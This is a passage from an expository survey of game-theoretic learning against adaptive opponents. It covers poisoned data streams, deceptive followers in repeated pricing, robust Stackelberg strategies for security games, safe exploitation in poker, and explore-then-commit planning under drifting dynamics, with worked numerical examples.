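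Steering the learner is harder if the opponent doesn't know her payoffs. Zhang and colleagues construct two games that look identical to him at the start. Whatever method he uses, in one of these games some low-regret learner can make him fall short of the Stackelberg payoff by an amount proportional to T. But if he can estimate her payoffs in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than T, he can explore first and then commit to a strategy slightly inside the best-response region he wants. Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible for some classes of learner, including one whose update rule and step sizes he knows. In these cases, the opponent can use learn-then-deploy to exploit a player who never stops learning.

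### Poisoned data

An adversary who can't predict the whole game may still corrupt some of the learner's data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who watches a continually updated model and chooses each false data point in response. Most earlier guarantees covered only adversaries who corrupt a fixed dataset before training begins.

In one of their examples, a learner estimates an average. After each observation z, she moves her estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards z. Suppose the true average is 0, honest observations have a variance of 1, and the adversary controls 5% of the data, which he can set anywhere between −10 and 10. If he always reports 10, her estimate settles around 0.5. With η = 0.01, her average squared error is 0.279, compared with 0.005 without poisoning.

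An adversary who watches the learner's estimate can do slightly more harm by pushing it in whichever direction it already leans. Bose and colleagues bound the damage from every such strategy at once. They assign a score to each possible estimate and find a number B such that, for any current estimate and any action by the adversary, the learner's loss in one round plus the expected change in the score is at most B. Over a long game the changes in the score average out to zero, so her average loss can't exceed B.

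With a score of θ²/η, the limit on her average squared error in this example is 0.25(1 − η) + 5.95η. For η = 0.01 this is 0.307, so an adversary who watches her estimate can do at most about 10% more damage than one who doesn't. For η = 0.1, constant reports of 10 give an error of 0.55, and the limit for an adaptive adversary is 0.82. A larger η helps her follow drift but makes poisoned data more harmful.

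A learner who stops updating is protected from later poisoning but keeps any error already in her estimate. If she averages her data over one contaminated learning phase and then commits to the result, she also ends up with an error of about 0.5, which remains after the adversary has gone. If she instead keeps updating with η = 0.01, the error halves within 69 rounds after the poisoning stops.

### Gaining from a fully strategic follower

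Learning can still be useful against an adversary who deceives the learner. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader facing a follower who plans for the whole game and is as patient as she is. His type is fixed, and she knows how likely each type is. Before the game, she commits to a rule for how her strategy will depend on his responses, and he knows this rule.

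The starting point is a known negative result about pricing. A seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same patient buyer can't earn more than by charging the best single-round price every time. Suppose his value for the item is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. A constant price of 96 earns her 32 a round on average. If she lowered the price after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 could refuse in order to get the lower price.

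A small change to the game makes learning worthwhile. In one of Albert and colleagues' examples, the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or offer a lottery between these prices, which the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw. Her best constant offer is a lottery with an average price of 35, which earns 23.3 a round. In a two-round game, she can earn an average of 26.2 a round by charging 61 first and switching to the lottery only if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 by paying 61 twice and only 61 by waiting for the lottery, so he buys at once.

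The same approach works in a longer game if the seller makes the buyer wait long enough. Over 100 rounds, she can charge 61 for the first 43 and offer the lottery for the remaining 57 only if he has refused every time. The highest-value buyer gains 3,500 by always paying 61 and 3,477 by holding out, so he has no reason to pretend his value is lower. She earns about 27 a round. This is learn-then-deploy with a learning phase of 43 rounds. An honest buyer's first answer would have told her what she needed to know, but she needs the other 42 rounds to make lying unprofitable.

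Albert and colleagues prove that such opportunities are common. Under mild conditions, the probability that a random game fails their test for profitable learning shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of follower types. They also generated 100 random games at each of several sizes. With five actions on each side, 40 games passed the test when there were two types and 71 when there were five. With five types and 15 follower actions, 98 passed. The proof guarantees only a small gain, because the leader waits until the last round to use what she has learned.

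The result depends on the leader's goal as well as on the game. It concerns her average payoff over the types she expects. Albert and colleagues contrast it with work by Balseiro, Kim and Russo, who found that a constant policy is best under certain conditions if the leader cares only about the worst case.

In a security game with two targets and two equally likely attacker types, the best policy raised the defender's average payoff from 0.5 in a single round to 0.588 over five rounds. Some of that gain may come from her ability to promise future rewards rather than from learning, since the experiment doesn't separate the two.

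Albert and colleagues also tested First-k, a policy that learns for k rounds and then holds a fixed strategy. In random games with k = 3, it earned as much as the best policy when games lasted up to four rounds. This was inevitable, because only the first three responses in such games can affect a later choice. In games of five to seven rounds, where the best policy was too slow to compute, First-k earned an average of 0.96, compared with about 0.94 for the best constant strategy when the follower can report his type. All these games assume that the follower's type never changes.

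## Fixed strategies designed for a moving adversary

A player who wants to stop learning can prepare for drift in two ways. She can choose a strategy that still works after the adversary has changed, or she can learn the rule by which conditions change and plan her future actions around it.

### A safety margin

In the two-target game, the attacker strikes target 2 until a exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the coverage of target 1. More coverage of target 1 therefore keeps him on target 2 for longer. The table assumes that a starts at 1 and rises by 0.001 per round.

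| Coverage of target 1 | Loss per round before he switches | He switches when a passes | Rounds until he switches | Loss per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 222 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 500 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 10/11 | 0.91 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.91 |

With a coverage of 0.55, the defender loses 0.05 more per round at the start, but for 222 rounds she avoids the jump to a loss of 5. The best coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.55 over those rounds, so on average she loses only about 0.024 more per round than a defender who adjusts her coverage perfectly.

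The defender can also allow for estimation error. If she estimates a at 1, with an error of at most 0.05, and a rises by at most 0.0005 per round, then a can't exceed 1.2 within 300 rounds, so a coverage of about 0.545 is enough for those rounds.

The maximin strategy, 10/11, loses 0.91 wherever the attacker strikes, so no change in a can hurt her. A coverage of 0.55 does better only if he strikes target 1 in fewer than one in eleven rounds, because at that rate every coverage loses 0.91 on average. With a drift of 0.001 per round, a coverage of 0.55 therefore beats maximin in games of up to 244 rounds.

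The maximin guarantee depends on the defender's payoffs and on what the attacker can do. If the loss from an uncovered attack on target 1 rises from 10 to 20, a coverage of 10/11 on target 1 can lose 1.82 a round, while the new maximin strategy loses 0.95. If the attacker can instead strike both targets at once, the same coverage again loses 1.82, while always covering target 1 would lose only 1.

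### Choosing which changes to allow for

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods, by Letchford and colleagues and by Kiekintveld and colleagues, for a leader who knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs. She chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result over those intervals. If a lies between 1 and 1.5, she covers target 1 with probability 0.6. This guarantees that she loses at most 0.6 a round as long as a doesn't exceed 1.5, but if a stays at 1, she loses 0.1 a round more than necessary.

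Past drift is one source for the intervals. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use it to build a medical prediction model that needs little retraining. They fit a separate model to each past period and to the present, and treat weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. After discarding mixtures that predict current data poorly, they choose the model with the best worst-case performance across the remaining futures.

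They tested the method on suicide-risk prediction with hospital records from 2005 to 2021, and report that it stayed more stable than competing methods through both a change in diagnostic codes and the COVID-19 pandemic. The patients weren't trying to defeat the model, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would perform against opponents who look for changes outside the set.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender has estimated a at 0.8, 1.3 and 1 in three successive years. Mixtures of these values range from 0.8 to 1.3, so she would cover target 1 with probability 0.565. This protects her if a moves back and forth as it has before, but not if it starts to rise steadily.

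### Attackers who don't quite best-respond

A margin that protects against changing payoffs can fail if the attacker sometimes makes mistakes. Under quantal response with λ = 10 and a = 1, he strikes target 1 about 27% of the time when its coverage is 0.55. The defender then loses 1.61 a round, compared with the 0.91 she would lose with maximin.

One remedy is to limit how much his mistakes can cost her. De Nittis and Trovò describe MATCH, an algorithm that chooses a defender strategy under which any departure from the attacker's best response costs her at most β times what it costs him. In the two-target game with a = 1, an attacker who strikes target 1 when target 2 is better gives up 2p − 1, and she loses an extra 10 − 11p. The lowest coverage that satisfies the condition is

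p = (10 + β)/(11 + 2β)

With β = 0, this is the maximin strategy. Her coverage is 0.645 with β = 10 and 0.521 with β = 100. As β grows, it approaches 0.5, the best strategy against a perfect best-responder.

Gan and colleagues instead limit how far the follower's choice can fall short of his best response. In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader assumes the follower may choose any action whose payoff to him is less than δ below his best payoff. She picks the strategy that gives her the highest payoff when he chooses the worst of these actions for her.

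With a = 1 in the two-target game, such a follower may strike target 1 until coverage reaches (1 + δ)/2, so the robust strategy for δ = 0.1 is p = 0.55. Once δ exceeds about 0.82, the coverage needed to rule out target 1 would leave the defender worse off than maximin would, so the defender uses maximin.

It doesn't matter whether the attacker chooses a target because he is careless, misjudges the coverage, or has payoffs that have drifted. When a reaches 1.22 and p is 0.55, he is willing to strike target 1, which under the old payoffs is 0.1 worse than striking target 2. Drift alone then uses up the whole allowance. A careless attacker leaves less of the allowance for drift, so the defender has to choose δ to cover all three sources together.

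### What robustness costs the leader

The cost depends on how strongly the leader can influence the follower's choice. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap Δ as the largest number for which she can make any chosen follower action better for him than every other action by at least Δ. They put both players' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that for δ below Δ,

Robust payoff ≥ best Stackelberg payoff − δ/Δ

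The proof constructs such a strategy by mixing two others. The leader gives weight 1 − δ/Δ to her best ordinary commitment and the remaining weight to a strategy that makes the response she wants better for the follower than any other by Δ. Under the mixture, that response is still at least δ better for him than any other.

In the two-target game with a = 1, Δ is 1, because covering one target all the time makes the other better by 1. For δ = 0.1, the defender puts 90% weight on coverage 0.5 and 10% on coverage 1, which gives a coverage of 0.55. Her losses range from 0 to 10, so the theorem allows an extra loss of up to 1 per round, but the actual extra loss is 0.05.

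While δ is below Δ, the leader's robust payoff changes continuously with δ, whereas the payoff of an ordinary Stackelberg strategy can drop suddenly. The robust payoff always lies between the ordinary Stackelberg payoff and the maximin payoff, but neither the ordinary Stackelberg strategy nor the maximin strategy is a reliable substitute for the robust one. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both strategies fall short of the robust payoff by at least a quarter of the payoff range when the follower's response may be up to δ worse than his best.

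If the follower has n actions, computing a strategy within 1/(2n) of the best robust strategy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient on every large game. The exact method searches up to 2^n sets of near-best responses, which is 1,024 sets for 10 targets and about 10^15 for 50. The recipe with weights δ/Δ avoids this search, though it may give up more payoff than necessary.

The leader can also learn a robust strategy from samples. When the robust payoff is continuous, she needs on the order of 1/e² samples to come within a constant multiple of e of that payoff. This result assumes she can test any pair of actions and observe both players' payoffs. A park authority can't choose where poachers strike or observe what an attack is worth to them.

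Having several followers adds uncertainty, because they respond to each other as well as to the leader and may settle into different equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that the set of possible equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's strategy. The paper therefore evaluates her strategy using approximate equilibria, so that the result doesn't depend on the followers reaching an exact equilibrium.

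### Trusting a model only partly

In zero-sum games, the maximin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy and guarantees the value of the game, the best expected payoff a player can secure. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least this value in expectation. A looser standard, ε-safety, allows a strategy's worst expected payoff to fall below the value of the game by at most ε. This shortfall is called the strategy's exploitability.

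The two-target game is zero-sum when a = 10. Suppose all past attacks were on target 2. If the defender lowered her coverage of target 1 from 10/11 to 0.81, her loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.81 if the attacker struck target 2 again, but rise to 1.91 if he switched to target 1. She would risk losing an extra 1 to save 0.1, so she should do this only if she is more than 10/11 sure that he will keep striking target 2.

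Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a way to make this trade-off in large games. The player assumes that her opponent follows her model of him with probability w and is otherwise free to play as well as he can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) represents this as a game that starts with a biased coin flip, which only the opponent sees. The flip determines whether he has to follow the model or can choose his own strategy. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

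With w = 0 she plays an equilibrium of the original game, and with w = 1 she plays a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for w above zero, no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

A short calculation limits the risk. Let G be how much more than the value of the game she earns if the model is right, and let E be her exploitability. In the modified game she earns at least as much as she would with an ordinary equilibrium strategy, so wG − (1 − w)E can't be negative. Therefore

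E ≤ G × w/(1 − w)

With w = 0.5, she can risk at most what she stands to gain, and with w = 0.9, up to nine times that. The actual risk can be much lower. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports tests of a related method in Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker. With w = 0.5, the method's exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain.

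### Best responses against the wrong opponent

Johanson and colleagues measured how these strategies performed against opponents other than the one the player studied. They used two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and typically observed a program for five million hands before computing a response to it. They set w so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand.

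| Program studied | Best response against that program | Best response, average against eight programs | Restricted response against that program | Restricted response, average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A near-equilibrium program won an average of 56 against the same eight opponents without studying any of them. The restricted responses came close to or exceeded this average, and each won more against its intended opponent than the near-equilibrium program did. However, they gave up a large part of the possible gain against weak opponents. Against A60, for example, the restricted response won about a quarter as much as the best response.

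Programs S1239 and S1399 show the effect of a small change, since the same method produced both and only its running time differed. A best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. For restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111. With the partial trust of a restricted response, the change therefore lowered winnings by about 5% rather than about 30%.

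These results depended on a good model of the opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, increasing w made the player easier to exploit and lowered her winnings against the real opponent. A million games in which the opponent played against himself were of no use, because he avoided many situations and his play in them had to be guessed. Data from games against a player who never folded worked much better, since she drew him into those situations.

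Their remedy, called a data biased response, sets a separate w for each situation, based on how much data the player has there. She relies on the model where she has seen the opponent act often, and assumes he may play his best where she hasn't. This protects her against gaps in the data, but old observations can still make her too confident in the model after he changes his strategy.

General-sum games need a different safeguard, because an opponent who pursues his own interests isn't necessarily trying to hurt the player. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a response whose two settings are the player's confidence in her prediction and the worst-case risk she will accept.

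### Checking a strategy before using it

A player can also test the finished strategy instead of relying on the method that produced it. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Li and Huang propose a procedure for zero-sum games small enough for exact calculation. The player first looks for actions that the opponent takes more or less often than an equilibrium player would. She counts an action only when the whole confidence interval for its frequency lies outside a margin around the equilibrium frequency.

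She then computes restricted responses with different values of w and calculates each one's exploitability in the original game. She uses a strategy only if its exploitability is within a budget she has set in advance. Her expected loss relative to the value of the game then stays within that budget against any opponent, including one who has changed or deceived her. An error in her model can reduce her gain but can't push her expected loss over the budget.

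In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 chips a hand and tested the procedure against 24 opponents over 800 hands each. In the final fifth of the hands, it gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand, while exact best responses would have gained 1.169. A player who used the same model but tossed a coin to choose between a best response and an equilibrium strategy gained slightly more, 0.227, but one of her strategies had an exploitability of 2.04, almost 14 times the budget.

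Another test used an opponent who first showed an obvious weakness and then switched to a best response once the player tried to exploit it. The player lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

With the safeguard, the player is slow to exploit opponents who make many small mistakes. Of 12 such opponents, she found enough evidence to act against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. An opponent who drifts may change again before the player has that much evidence. She revised her strategy up to six times in the 800-hand games, but the limit on her loss applies to each strategy however long she keeps it, as long as the game and its payoffs stay the same.

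### Learning how conditions change

Sometimes the player can predict the drift. In the distance game, a player names a number each round and loses an amount equal to its distance from a moving mark. Suppose the mark moves by 0.0001 a round for 10,000 rounds, and she observes it only for the first 1,000, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. She loses about 0.5 a round afterward if she keeps naming the average observed position, but only about 0.04 if she fits a straight line to her observations and names the position it predicts for each round.

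Her plan is fixed, but the numbers she names change. A small error in the estimated speed adds up over the rounds, so her typical error grows to about 0.1 by the end of the game. The plan also depends on the mark keeping its speed. If the mark turns back after round 5,000, she loses about 0.28 a round even with a perfect estimate of the original speed, while a player who keeps naming the average learned position loses about 0.23.

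Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, study a harder version in which the player's actions help to move the conditions. The reward depends on her action and on a hidden state, which changes according to

Next state = A × current state + B × action + noise

The reward is the action multiplied by C times the state, plus noise. The player doesn't know A, B or C, which are matrices when the state and action have several components. The state must be stable, meaning that the effect of each past action fades over time.

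For example, a music service plays either jazz (+1) or folk (−1) to a listener who tires of whatever she has just heard. Her state is half its previous value plus the last action, and the reward is −1 times the action times the state. If the service always plays jazz, the state approaches 2 and the reward approaches −2. If it alternates, the reward approaches 2/3, which is the highest long-run average that any sequence planned in advance can achieve.

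The algorithm of Choi and colleagues finds such a sequence in two phases.

1. For the first H rounds, the player chooses each component of her action at random, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and records the rewards.
2. She uses linear regression to estimate how the current reward depends on the current action combined with each of the last L actions. In the music example, the true coefficients are −1 for the previous action, −0.5 for the one before and −0.25 for the one before that.
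3. She treats the effects of actions more than L rounds old as zero, since they have almost faded.
4. She computes the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward for the remaining rounds, and plays it without revision.

Random actions make the estimates possible because past actions are then unrelated to each other, so the player can separate their effects. She needs only the combined effect of each past action on the reward, not A, B and C themselves.

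The trade-off between exploration and estimation error is the same as against an unchanging adversary, so with H of order T^(2/3), regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. Regret grows more slowly than T even if the state changes every round, because the law governing the state stays the same.

Planning the sequence is NP-hard, and the regret bound assumes that the player solves this problem. In simulations, Choi and colleagues used an approximate method that came very close to the optimum in games short enough to check, and regret grew at about the predicted rate. When they used a faster but less accurate method, regret grew almost in proportion to T, even though the player learned the dynamics in the same way.

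### What a preplanned sequence misses

Choi and colleagues define regret against the best sequence that a player could plan in advance. A player who responds to what she observes may do much better. Suppose that, after each round, random events also move the music listener's state up or down by 3 with equal probability. These shocks average to zero, so alternating genres still earns 2/3 per round.

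If the reward contains no other noise, the service can work out the listener's state from each reward, predict her next state and play the opposite genre. This earns an average of 1.5 per round. A service that alternates genres has almost no regret under Choi and colleagues' definition, but it earns less than half as much as one that keeps using feedback.

The law also has to stay fixed. If the listener starts to enjoy repetition, the reward changes sign, and alternating genres loses 2/3 a round instead of gaining 2/3. In a security game, A, B and C would describe how attackers react to patrols and how those reactions affect the defender. If an attacker changed how he reacts, the defender's plan would become unreliable, even if she had learned his earlier behaviour perfectly.

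### The separation principle

The separation principle lets a player design the estimator and the controller independently in systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The player has to know the law of motion but sees the state only through noisy observations. She first uses the Kalman filter to calculate the expected state from all her data. She then chooses the action that would be best if this estimate were exact.

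Suppose she wants to keep a quantity x at zero and loses x² each round. Between rounds, x changes by her action plus a random shock with variance 1, and she observes x with an error of variance 1. In the long run, the Kalman filter estimates x as 0.618 times her latest observation. Her best action is to move x back by that amount, and she loses an average of 1.618 per round.

She can design the two parts separately for two reasons. First, she knows her own action and can subtract its effect, so her uncertainty about x is the same whatever she does. Second, because her loss is quadratic, this uncertainty adds the same amount to her expected loss whichever action she chooses, so only her estimate of x affects which action is best.

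The rule can stay the same forever, but she has to keep observing x and updating the estimate. If she set x to exactly zero and then stopped observing and acting, the shocks would accumulate, and her expected loss would reach 100 per round after 100 rounds. The principle therefore doesn't justify learn-then-deploy.

The two-target game doesn't satisfy the principle even with full-information feedback, where the defender's coverage has no effect on what she learns. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The best coverage for its expected value of 1 is 0.5. With that coverage, she loses 0.5 if a is 0.8 and 5 if a is 1.2, an average of 2.75. With a coverage of 0.545, she loses only 0.545 in both cases. She can still build the estimator separately, but it has to output the likely values and their probabilities instead of a single number.

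### Actions that also gather information

The principle fails more fundamentally when the player's actions affect what she learns. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem around 1960 and called it dual control, because each action both steers the system and tests it.

Suppose x is 1 and the player wants to bring it to zero, again losing x² each round. Her action moves x by the same amount, but she doesn't know whether it moves x up or down. If both directions are equally likely, she estimates the action's average effect as zero. Acting on this estimate, she does nothing, so x stays at 1, she loses 1 every round, and she never learns the direction.

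A small test would solve the problem. If she acts with a strength of 0.1, x becomes 1.1 or 0.9, and her expected loss in that round is 1.01. If there is no noise, the result tells her the direction, and she can bring x to zero in the next round. Noise would require a larger test or several tests, and she would have to weigh the loss they add against the value of the information for the rest of the game.

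The model of Choi and colleagues has the same difficulty, because the reward reveals the state only through the state's product with the action. They cite Sattar and colleagues (2025), who found that the best feedback policy in a related control problem isn't the linear function of the estimated state that the separation principle would give.

Under bandit feedback, a defender in a Stackelberg game also faces a dual control problem. Her coverage determines both her loss and how much she learns about the attacker's payoffs from his choice. The best policy must account for how each action affects everything she might learn and do later, so it is rarely feasible to compute in a long game. Explore-then-commit makes the problem manageable by having her choose actions for information in the first phase and ignore their information value in the second.
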